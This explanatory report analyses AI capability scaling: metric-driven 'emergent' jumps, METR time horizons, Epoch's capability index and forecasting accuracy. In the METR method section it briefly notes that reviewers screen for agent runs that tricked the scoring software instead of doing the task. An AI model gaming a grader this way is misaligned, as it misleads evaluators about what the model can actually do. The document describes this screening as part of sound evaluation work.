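If only perfect answers count, the two smallest models score almost zero, and accuracy then rises steeply with model size. Counting wrong tokens instead shows progress from the smallest model onward. Requiring five correct tokens instead of one shifts the accuracy curve to models 25 times as large. Like a longer chain of steps, it does not make the rise steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. The gradual metric mainly shows the same improvement at smaller model sizes.

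Small test sets can exaggerate the effect. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on about nine in ten tests of 100 questions, so it looks unable to do the task. Large gaps between the model sizes tested can also exaggerate the effect, because they hide the middle of the curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but token edit distance for the same outputs improved smoothly. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the theory predicts.

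They then looked at published results from BIG-bench. To find jumps, they used a score that divides a model family's total improvement by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). Eight models that improve by equal steps would score 7, whereas the eight GPT-3 models in the addition example score about 33. Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-bench tasks, at most five showed any jumps by this measure. In a list Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the jumps appeared under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice metric that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

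The researchers also rescored LaMDA on the same tasks, and the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice metric with the Brier score. The Brier score measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed limit, the score rose sharply at a certain size. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the metric required several correct answers in a row. These experiments show that a strict metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

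### Where the critique falls short

A curve through four models can miss a lot of detail, and the addition results from eight models are harder to reconcile with a smooth loss. Under the theory, −ln(accuracy) equals the loss per token times L, the length of the answer. This quantity fell by a factor of 1.8 from the 125M model to the 6.7B model, then by a factor of 3.6 from the 6.7B model to the 13B model. L cancels out of both ratios, so no choice of L can make a single power law fit. Schaeffer and colleagues do not insist on a power law, but the loss per token would still have to drop unusually fast between the 6.7B and 13B models.

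The jumps could have other explanations. The formula treats each answer as a random draw, but a model that always gives its most likely answer switches from wrong to right on a question as soon as the right answer becomes the most likely. If that happens on many questions at similar model sizes, accuracy can rise steeply while the probabilities change slowly. Wei and colleagues had already examined the loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. On all six, the loss improved before the scores did, as expected if the critique is right, so the metric had hidden early progress. On the three tasks where the model writes out an answer, however, the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where the scores jumped.

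Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jumps remained. The 92% figure should also be compared with the share of BIG-bench tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps would appear under them even if the metric made no difference.

The test with the Brier score has a subtler problem, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the answers. On questions with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it 100% probability has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 because it is less confident, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer.

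Part of LaMDA's smooth improvement in loss may have come from something other than telling right answers from wrong ones. On the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, larger models gave less extreme probabilities, so the loss fell for wrong options as well as right ones. The two losses separated only at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

### Thresholds in pre-training loss

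In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more training data.

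On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam; and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

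Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2 and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives all four options equal probability. This is good evidence that some abilities start to appear only at a certain loss, even when measured with continuous metrics.

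Past the threshold, however, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell further, rather than jumping. The researchers did not test the mathematics problems with continuous metrics, so the critique still stands for those. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their data and their way of dividing text into tokens, so nobody can use it to predict when another developer's model will acquire an ability. They add that larger models may not have any new thresholds of this kind.

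### Sudden changes within and between training runs

OpenAI's addition results came from one model of each size. Developers rarely repeat a large training run because of the expense, so a jump between two sizes may be partly luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured the role of luck by training many small models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data.

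One experiment trained models with 200 random seeds at each model size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models nearly always wrong and others mostly right. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

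Suppose a training run has a 20% chance of learning a skill at one model size and an 80% chance at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. This result would look like a threshold between the two sizes, even though one in five runs at the smaller size would learn the skill.

Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. The critique's smooth curves and the sudden change in a model can therefore both be real, because the probability of learning a skill changes gradually with size, while each model either learns it or doesn't.

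To get closer to real language models, the researchers took Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and replaced part of its final layers with random values. They then trained 80 such copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it never learned to answer in the required form, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters did at least about as well as guessing.

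A model's MMLU score can jump because the model has learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, without any sudden gain in knowledge. But the format probably doesn't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because performance on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied individual training runs. They used Pythia, a public family of models with copies saved throughout training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability the model gave the correct number stayed very low for much of the run, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps, so the change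 took less than 1% of training. Its timing varied with the seed. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did.

The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. To test whether this change caused the leap, the researchers took a copy of the model from just before it and gave that copy 16 attention patterns from a copy from just after. This recovered most of the improvement. Because the probability itself leapt, a different scoring rule would not have removed the jump.

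Skills could arrive this suddenly even while the overall loss stays smooth. Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task with 16 separate rules. The total loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply when the model learned individual rules. A language model has far more to learn, so thousands of small drops could blend into a smooth curve, as changes on separate jobs do in an average score. The results of Zhao and colleagues fit this account, since the losses of their 80 Qwen runs formed a single cluster on general text but not on MMLU questions.

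Other evidence for transitions during training is weaker. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tested the grammar of models with 35 to 130 million parameters during training. The models first did well on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and only later on the rest. But this shows a delay more than a jump, and the researchers chose grammatical rules for which a transition would fit within their short training runs. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained only one model, with 3.6 million parameters, on Shakespeare. They found a point at which it switched from fragments to whole words, with no sign of the switch in the loss.

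These experiments on seeds or single runs used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and those that followed models through pre-training used at most 410 million. The largest model that Du and colleagues trained had fewer than a fifth as many parameters as GPT-3. The results show that sudden learning can happen in this type of network, but not how often it happens in the most capable models. Larger models also learned these simple skills earlier and more reliably, so a developer of large models might see sudden learning only in skills that are still rare or difficult for those models. A leap during training affects users only if the previous released model lacked the skill.

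### Attempts to forecast a jump

If a smooth quantity underlies a jump, measuring that quantity should make it possible to predict the jump. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI forecast how often the model would pass HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python programs and software checks them. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the forecast was accurate for the subset of problems reported in detail.

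The method tracked the average of −ln(pass rate), which fell along a power law as computing increased. Suppose a small model passes a problem once in 1,000 attempts, so that −ln(pass rate) is 6.9. If this figure halves with every tenfold increase in computing, the expected pass rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, then 18%, then 42%. Ten attempts by the small model would probably all fail, but with 100,000 attempts a researcher could forecast the whole rise.

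But the method works only if small models succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecasts. It also had to assume that the trend would continue, which is doubtful if abilities have thresholds like those Du and colleagues found.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when an ability will appear, using models that still do no better than chance. They fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models. With more examples, it appeared in still weaker ones. They fitted a curve to this shift to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability.

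A fourfold increase in computing is small in model development. GPT-3's largest version took about 14 times as much computing as the 13B version, and PaLM's largest took almost nine times as much as its second largest. Still, the result suggests that some abilities that seem absent can be elicited with few resources, which matters to anyone who needs to know what a model could do when other people use it.

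Schaeffer, whose critique had stressed that progress was predictable under the right metric, later worked with other colleagues on why forecasts so often fail. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that the scaling laws for pre-training loss are well established, while research on specific abilities is much less conclusive. For multiple-choice tests, it attributes much of the difficulty to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%, but also raises that of one wrong option from 1% to 5%. The loss on the right answer has improved, yet the model now gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability will shift among particular wrong answers as well as towards the right one.

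Zhao and colleagues conclude from experiments with random seeds that a forecaster needs to estimate both how likely a run is to learn the skill and how well a successful run will perform. Even a perfect estimate of that likelihood would give only the odds that the one model a developer trains will learn the skill.

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times as much computing as GPT-3. Scores had stayed at chance because the earlier models were too small.

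### When a near miss is worthless

The critique shows that a jump in a score does not prove that the model changed abruptly, because the metric may have created the jump. This result is narrower than the conclusion people sometimes draw from it, that AI will change what people can do only gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and their argument concerns the models' outputs, not what those outputs are worth to anyone.

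For some purposes, exact match best reflects that worth. A password with one wrong character does not open an account, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit may go to a stranger. Wei and colleagues kept exact match for two BIG-bench tasks, including word unscrambling, because partial credit would have made no sense. In the illustrative table above, the model with 10 billion parameters gets 73% of tokens right, but a user who needs all five tokens to be right gets a usable answer only 21% of the time. The steep exact-match curve therefore reflects the model's usefulness to that user more accurately than the smooth per-token curve.

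For other purposes, partial credit better reflects how useful an output is. A translator can correct a draft with a few wrong words much faster than they can write a new one, so each reduction in errors saves some time. The right metric can even differ for the same output, depending on how it is used. A total with one wrong digit is useful to an accountant who can see which digit is wrong, but it may be worse than no answer if it goes straight into an automatic payment. As with delegation, much depends on how hard it is to find and fix errors, which researchers cannot determine by studying the model alone.

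The spacing of releases can also create sudden jumps for users. These experiments plot ability against size or computing, not time. If a developer in the illustrative example released the model with 1 billion parameters and then the one with 100 billion, its customers would go from 0.7% to 61% perfect answers overnight. The underlying curve would still be smooth, but the developer would have skipped the middle of it.

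The critique is more useful as advice on how to get warning of a sudden rise. In that example, the number of wrong tokens per answer falls by a third between the two smallest models, while perfect answers remain below 1%. But to use such a signal, someone has to choose the right quantity in advance and know how it translates into complete successes. They also need either the model's token probabilities or enough computing power to run thousands of attempts. Developers have both for their own unreleased models, but outsiders who see only published pass rates may have no warning until the rise has begun.

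## Timed tasks and capability indices: how smooth the measured trends are

A single benchmark can track progress only while scores are between its floor and its ceiling. To follow progress for years, researchers need a scale that outlasts any one benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people, while Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an index. Both methods show fairly smooth progress that has sped up since 2024. But both average over many tasks, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual tasks.

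### How METR computes a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task's length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

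Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring software instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t = h, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's original results for the model were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

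The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

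### A trend of doublings

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days (just over four months) since 2023, or 89 days counting only from 2024. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

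The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models. It counts a working week as 40 hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
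| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 hours | – |

Part of the drop in doubling time from seven months to four comes from a change in the tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, which made the trend steeper although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

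Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the two models Carlini compared on the compiler project, came out two and a half months apart. A doubling every four months would have lengthened the horizon by a factor of 1.5 in that time, but the estimates in the table rose by a factor of 2.3. This could be the jump that didn't show up on SWE-bench Verified, but the two confidence intervals overlap too much to tell. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling error, which reduced its published estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, as tdko reported.

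The intervals are wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. In May 2026 it added a warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Its estimates were therefore least precise for the most capable models, which matter most for detecting a jump.

The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every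 horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they double. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date when models reach a given task length by a little over four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose almost as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold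 gains.

This helps to explain why the horizon grew so quickly in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later, a doubling every two and a half months. Most of that growth was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. But over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, the horizon was well beyond that range and still doubling every four months or slightly less. So the uneven scale may have exaggerated the speed-up but cannot account for all of it.

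### Work that needs judgement

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and software can check the results. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The November update therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

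These results show that a model with a time horizon of a working week can't necessarily do all the work a researcher does in a week. They are weaker evidence about how long that gap will last, because when every design fails, the score is at its floor, and the next model could be close to success or far from it.

METR had seen a similar gap before. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests were used. In other fields METR has studied, horizons also grow exponentially, but from different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend suggests.

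### An index built from S-curves

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on a method from educational testing called item response theory, which makes it possible to compare pupils who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A third number, the slope s, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The expected score is an S-curve in the difference between capability and difficulty:

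expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

As with any S-curve, the score gives much information about the model only when C is fairly close to D. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes how to estimate all these numbers together from around 40 benchmarks. Some models have scores on both an old test and a newer, harder one. These shared scores put the two tests on the same scale, so the index can keep rising after the old test has saturated.

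A capability index can rise steadily while scores on particular benchmarks jump. Suppose, for example, that two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but the first has a slope of 0.2 and the second 0.05. As capability rises from 140 to 160, the expected score on the first climbs from 12% to 88%, and on the second only from 38% to 62%. Epoch AI publishes curves of this kind for real benchmarks, and a steep curve is a sign that the benchmark will saturate quickly.

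However, the index is smooth partly because of the statistical model used to calculate it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The index also reduces each AI model to a single number, although models have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A model can therefore improve sharply in one field while the general index rises only a little.

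### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

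Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and one for other models. There was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and progress afterwards was two to three times as fast. This is some of the best evidence for a sudden change across many tasks, because the measures are gradual rather than all-or-nothing.

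The cause is less clear. In the same few months, developers began using much more computing power when models answer questions and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning. On individual measures, several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the data do not rule out a gradual acceleration without a break.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may have sped up much less in other kinds of work.

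By late 2026, the best models were far above METR's original seven-month trend. If the horizon had kept doubling at that pace from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, it would have reached about 16 hours in October 2026. Doubling every four months would have given 36 hours, close to the figure for GPT-6 Astra. On this measure, the newest models are on the steeper trend that began in 2024, not above it.

Anthropic's own capability index suggests a further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI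 in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's broader estimate of the acceleration. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained much of the change, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A model can score high on a capability index and still be unable to replace an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index.

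Like a sudden jump, faster progress shortens the warning before AI can do a task dependably, even if the curve has no break. If an index rises twice as fast, the time between the first occasional successes on a task and dependable ones is halved.

### What a 50% horizon hides

A model with a 50% success rate might succeed about half the time on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the others. METR's results for GPT-5 fall between these extremes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

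Opus 4.6 was also uneven on longer tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that the collection had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. How many of these tasks it could handle therefore depends on whether a user needs a single success or dependable results.

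The horizon can therefore rise smoothly even if each new model always completes a few tasks that its predecessor always failed. METR's breakdown covers only one model, so it doesn't show how often tasks make this switch in a single release or how often they first go through a long period of mixed results.

### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In this model, every minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. The chance of success is then

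p = 0.5^(t/h)

so it halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, much as a radioactive substance decays by half in each half-life. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of 80-hour tasks and 12.5% of 120-hour tasks. This is the arithmetic of a chain of steps, with minutes in place of steps.

The model also gives the horizon at any reliability. For 99%, it is h × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1.45% of the 50% horizon. So an agent that completes half of 40-hour tasks could be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

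METR's data for GPT-5 do not fit the simplest version, in which all tasks carry the same risk of failure per minute. That version puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, which would be 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR found 25. It also predicts too few tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. For tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the chance of success would range from 63% down to 40%, so GPT-5 would succeed in all six attempts on fewer than 7% of tasks and fail in all six on fewer than 5%. In METR's data, each happened on about a third of these tasks.

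Fithian's results are also hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per minute. If the risk were constant, an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute tasks (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21), but Fithian found that tasks of these two lengths are almost equally hard for AI. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues count against a constant risk too, since some models made more mistakes as a run went on, partly because of their own earlier errors.

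A less strict version lets the risk per minute differ between tasks. Agents then do better on very long tasks than the simple formula predicts, because some of those tasks have a low risk throughout. If the risks follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and progressively fewer high ones, the average success rate is exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's logistic curve with b = 1. A logistic fit is therefore compatible with a constant risk within each task, as long as the risk varies between tasks.

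GPT-5's curve was even flatter. Its two horizons of 137 and 25 minutes give b = ln(4)/ln(137/25), or about 0.81. The next table shows what the three curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk per minute on all tasks | 40 hours | 13 hours | 6.1 hours | 35 minutes |
| Risks that vary between tasks (b = 1) | 40 hours | 10 hours | 4.4 hours | 24 minutes |
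| Logistic curve with GPT-5's slope (b = 0.81) | 40 hours | 7.3 hours | 2.7 hours | 9 minutes |

With GPT-5's slope, the 99% horizon is about a quarter as long as under the constant failure rate. The result is very sensitive to the slope. If the agent's 80% horizon were a tenth of its 50% horizon (GPT-5's is between a fifth and a sixth), the 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. All these figures come from extending a curve far beyond the success rates that determine its shape, so they are better evidence of how uncertain the 99% horizon is than of its value.

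METR does not report a 99% horizon, for related reasons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. An agent would have to succeed 299 times in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%. Faulty tasks would also matter far more. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their tests, no agent could reach 99%. The audit of Terminal-Bench found that such faults are common.

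METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. If so, at a doubling every 3.6 months, models would take about 22 months to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length, assuming a constant failure rate, or 29 months with GPT-5's slope. A company that needs 99% reliability would have about two years' notice after models reach 50%, while an attacker who can keep trying might already be able to use them.

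The same curves show that the average success rate on tasks of a given length rises gradually. With GPT-5's slope, it would take about 28 months to rise from 10% to 90%, and under the constant failure rate it would take 16 months. In office work, success falls off even more slowly with task length, so the average rises more gradually still. If sudden changes are common, they must happen on particular tasks or through the thresholds at which people decide to use a model.

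### How well forecasters did

Forecasts of the time horizon have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, as developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours on the tasks METR was using then. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

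*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development runs out of control, was also too fast at first. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that it predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about one hour. Yet by November, Mowshowitz judged that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule, so a forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another.

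In 2026, forecasters underestimated progress. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra has since reached about 40 hours, which is already near the top of that range, though the comparison is rough because METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

The recent trend, continuing without a sudden break, is enough to explain this miss. Cotra started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. In a year, that would grow to 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, 40 hours if it doubled every four months, and 50 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Cotra's median was a compromise between the older, slower trend and the recent, faster one, and the faster one turned out to be right. At the current pace, the horizon also takes less than three months to grow from 24 to 40 hours,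 so a forecast can miss by many hours and still be only a few months off.

Another forecast from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Growth has not slowed so far. Tenfold growth in a year equals a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November.

Only a few weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, Cotra revised the forecast, guessing that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. On the current trend, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months, so this second forecast may prove too high. But Cotra also reasoned that the trend might steepen, because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks.

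A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to split between several people, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. But a project that would take one person a month usually has parts that others could work on separately. Cotra suggests that many such projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of almost any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.

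METR's definition excludes the simplest cases, since a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Cotra also doubts that long projects can be completely divided, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But if division works even for a large class of software projects, agents could go from week-long tasks to year-long projects much faster than the past doubling time implies. Testers would have trouble measuring the change in the time horizon, since they would need tasks that take people months, and even for day-long tasks METR has had to rely mostly on estimated times.

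## Ratings by experienced workers: gradual gains across thousands of tasks

METR's time horizon rests mainly on software problems that a program can check. Most office work can't be checked that way, so researchers at MIT asked people who know the work to judge what AI models produce. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways AI might take over tasks. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they get somewhat better at most tasks at once. The ratings look like a rising tide. They are good evidence about averages over many tasks but much weaker evidence about single tasks, and scores on two benchmarks that grade complete pieces of work have risen several times as fast.

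### How the survey worked

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones that a language model could speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words for these tasks, each with all the information needed for an answer. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

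Five models answered each scenario in at most 700 words. The models came from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, ranging from an open model with one billion parameters to GPT-5. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated all five answers and estimated how long the task would take a human. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. The median task took 2.75 hours, and a tenth took more than 25 hours.

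Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. An answer with a score of 1 to 3 needs substantial rework, and one with 4 to 6 is useful after edits. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, though it is only just sufficient. An 8 means the answer is as good as the average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The study counts a score of 7 or more as a success. Of 60,845 ratings, 60% met that standard, 49.7% were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9.

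### A curve that barely falls

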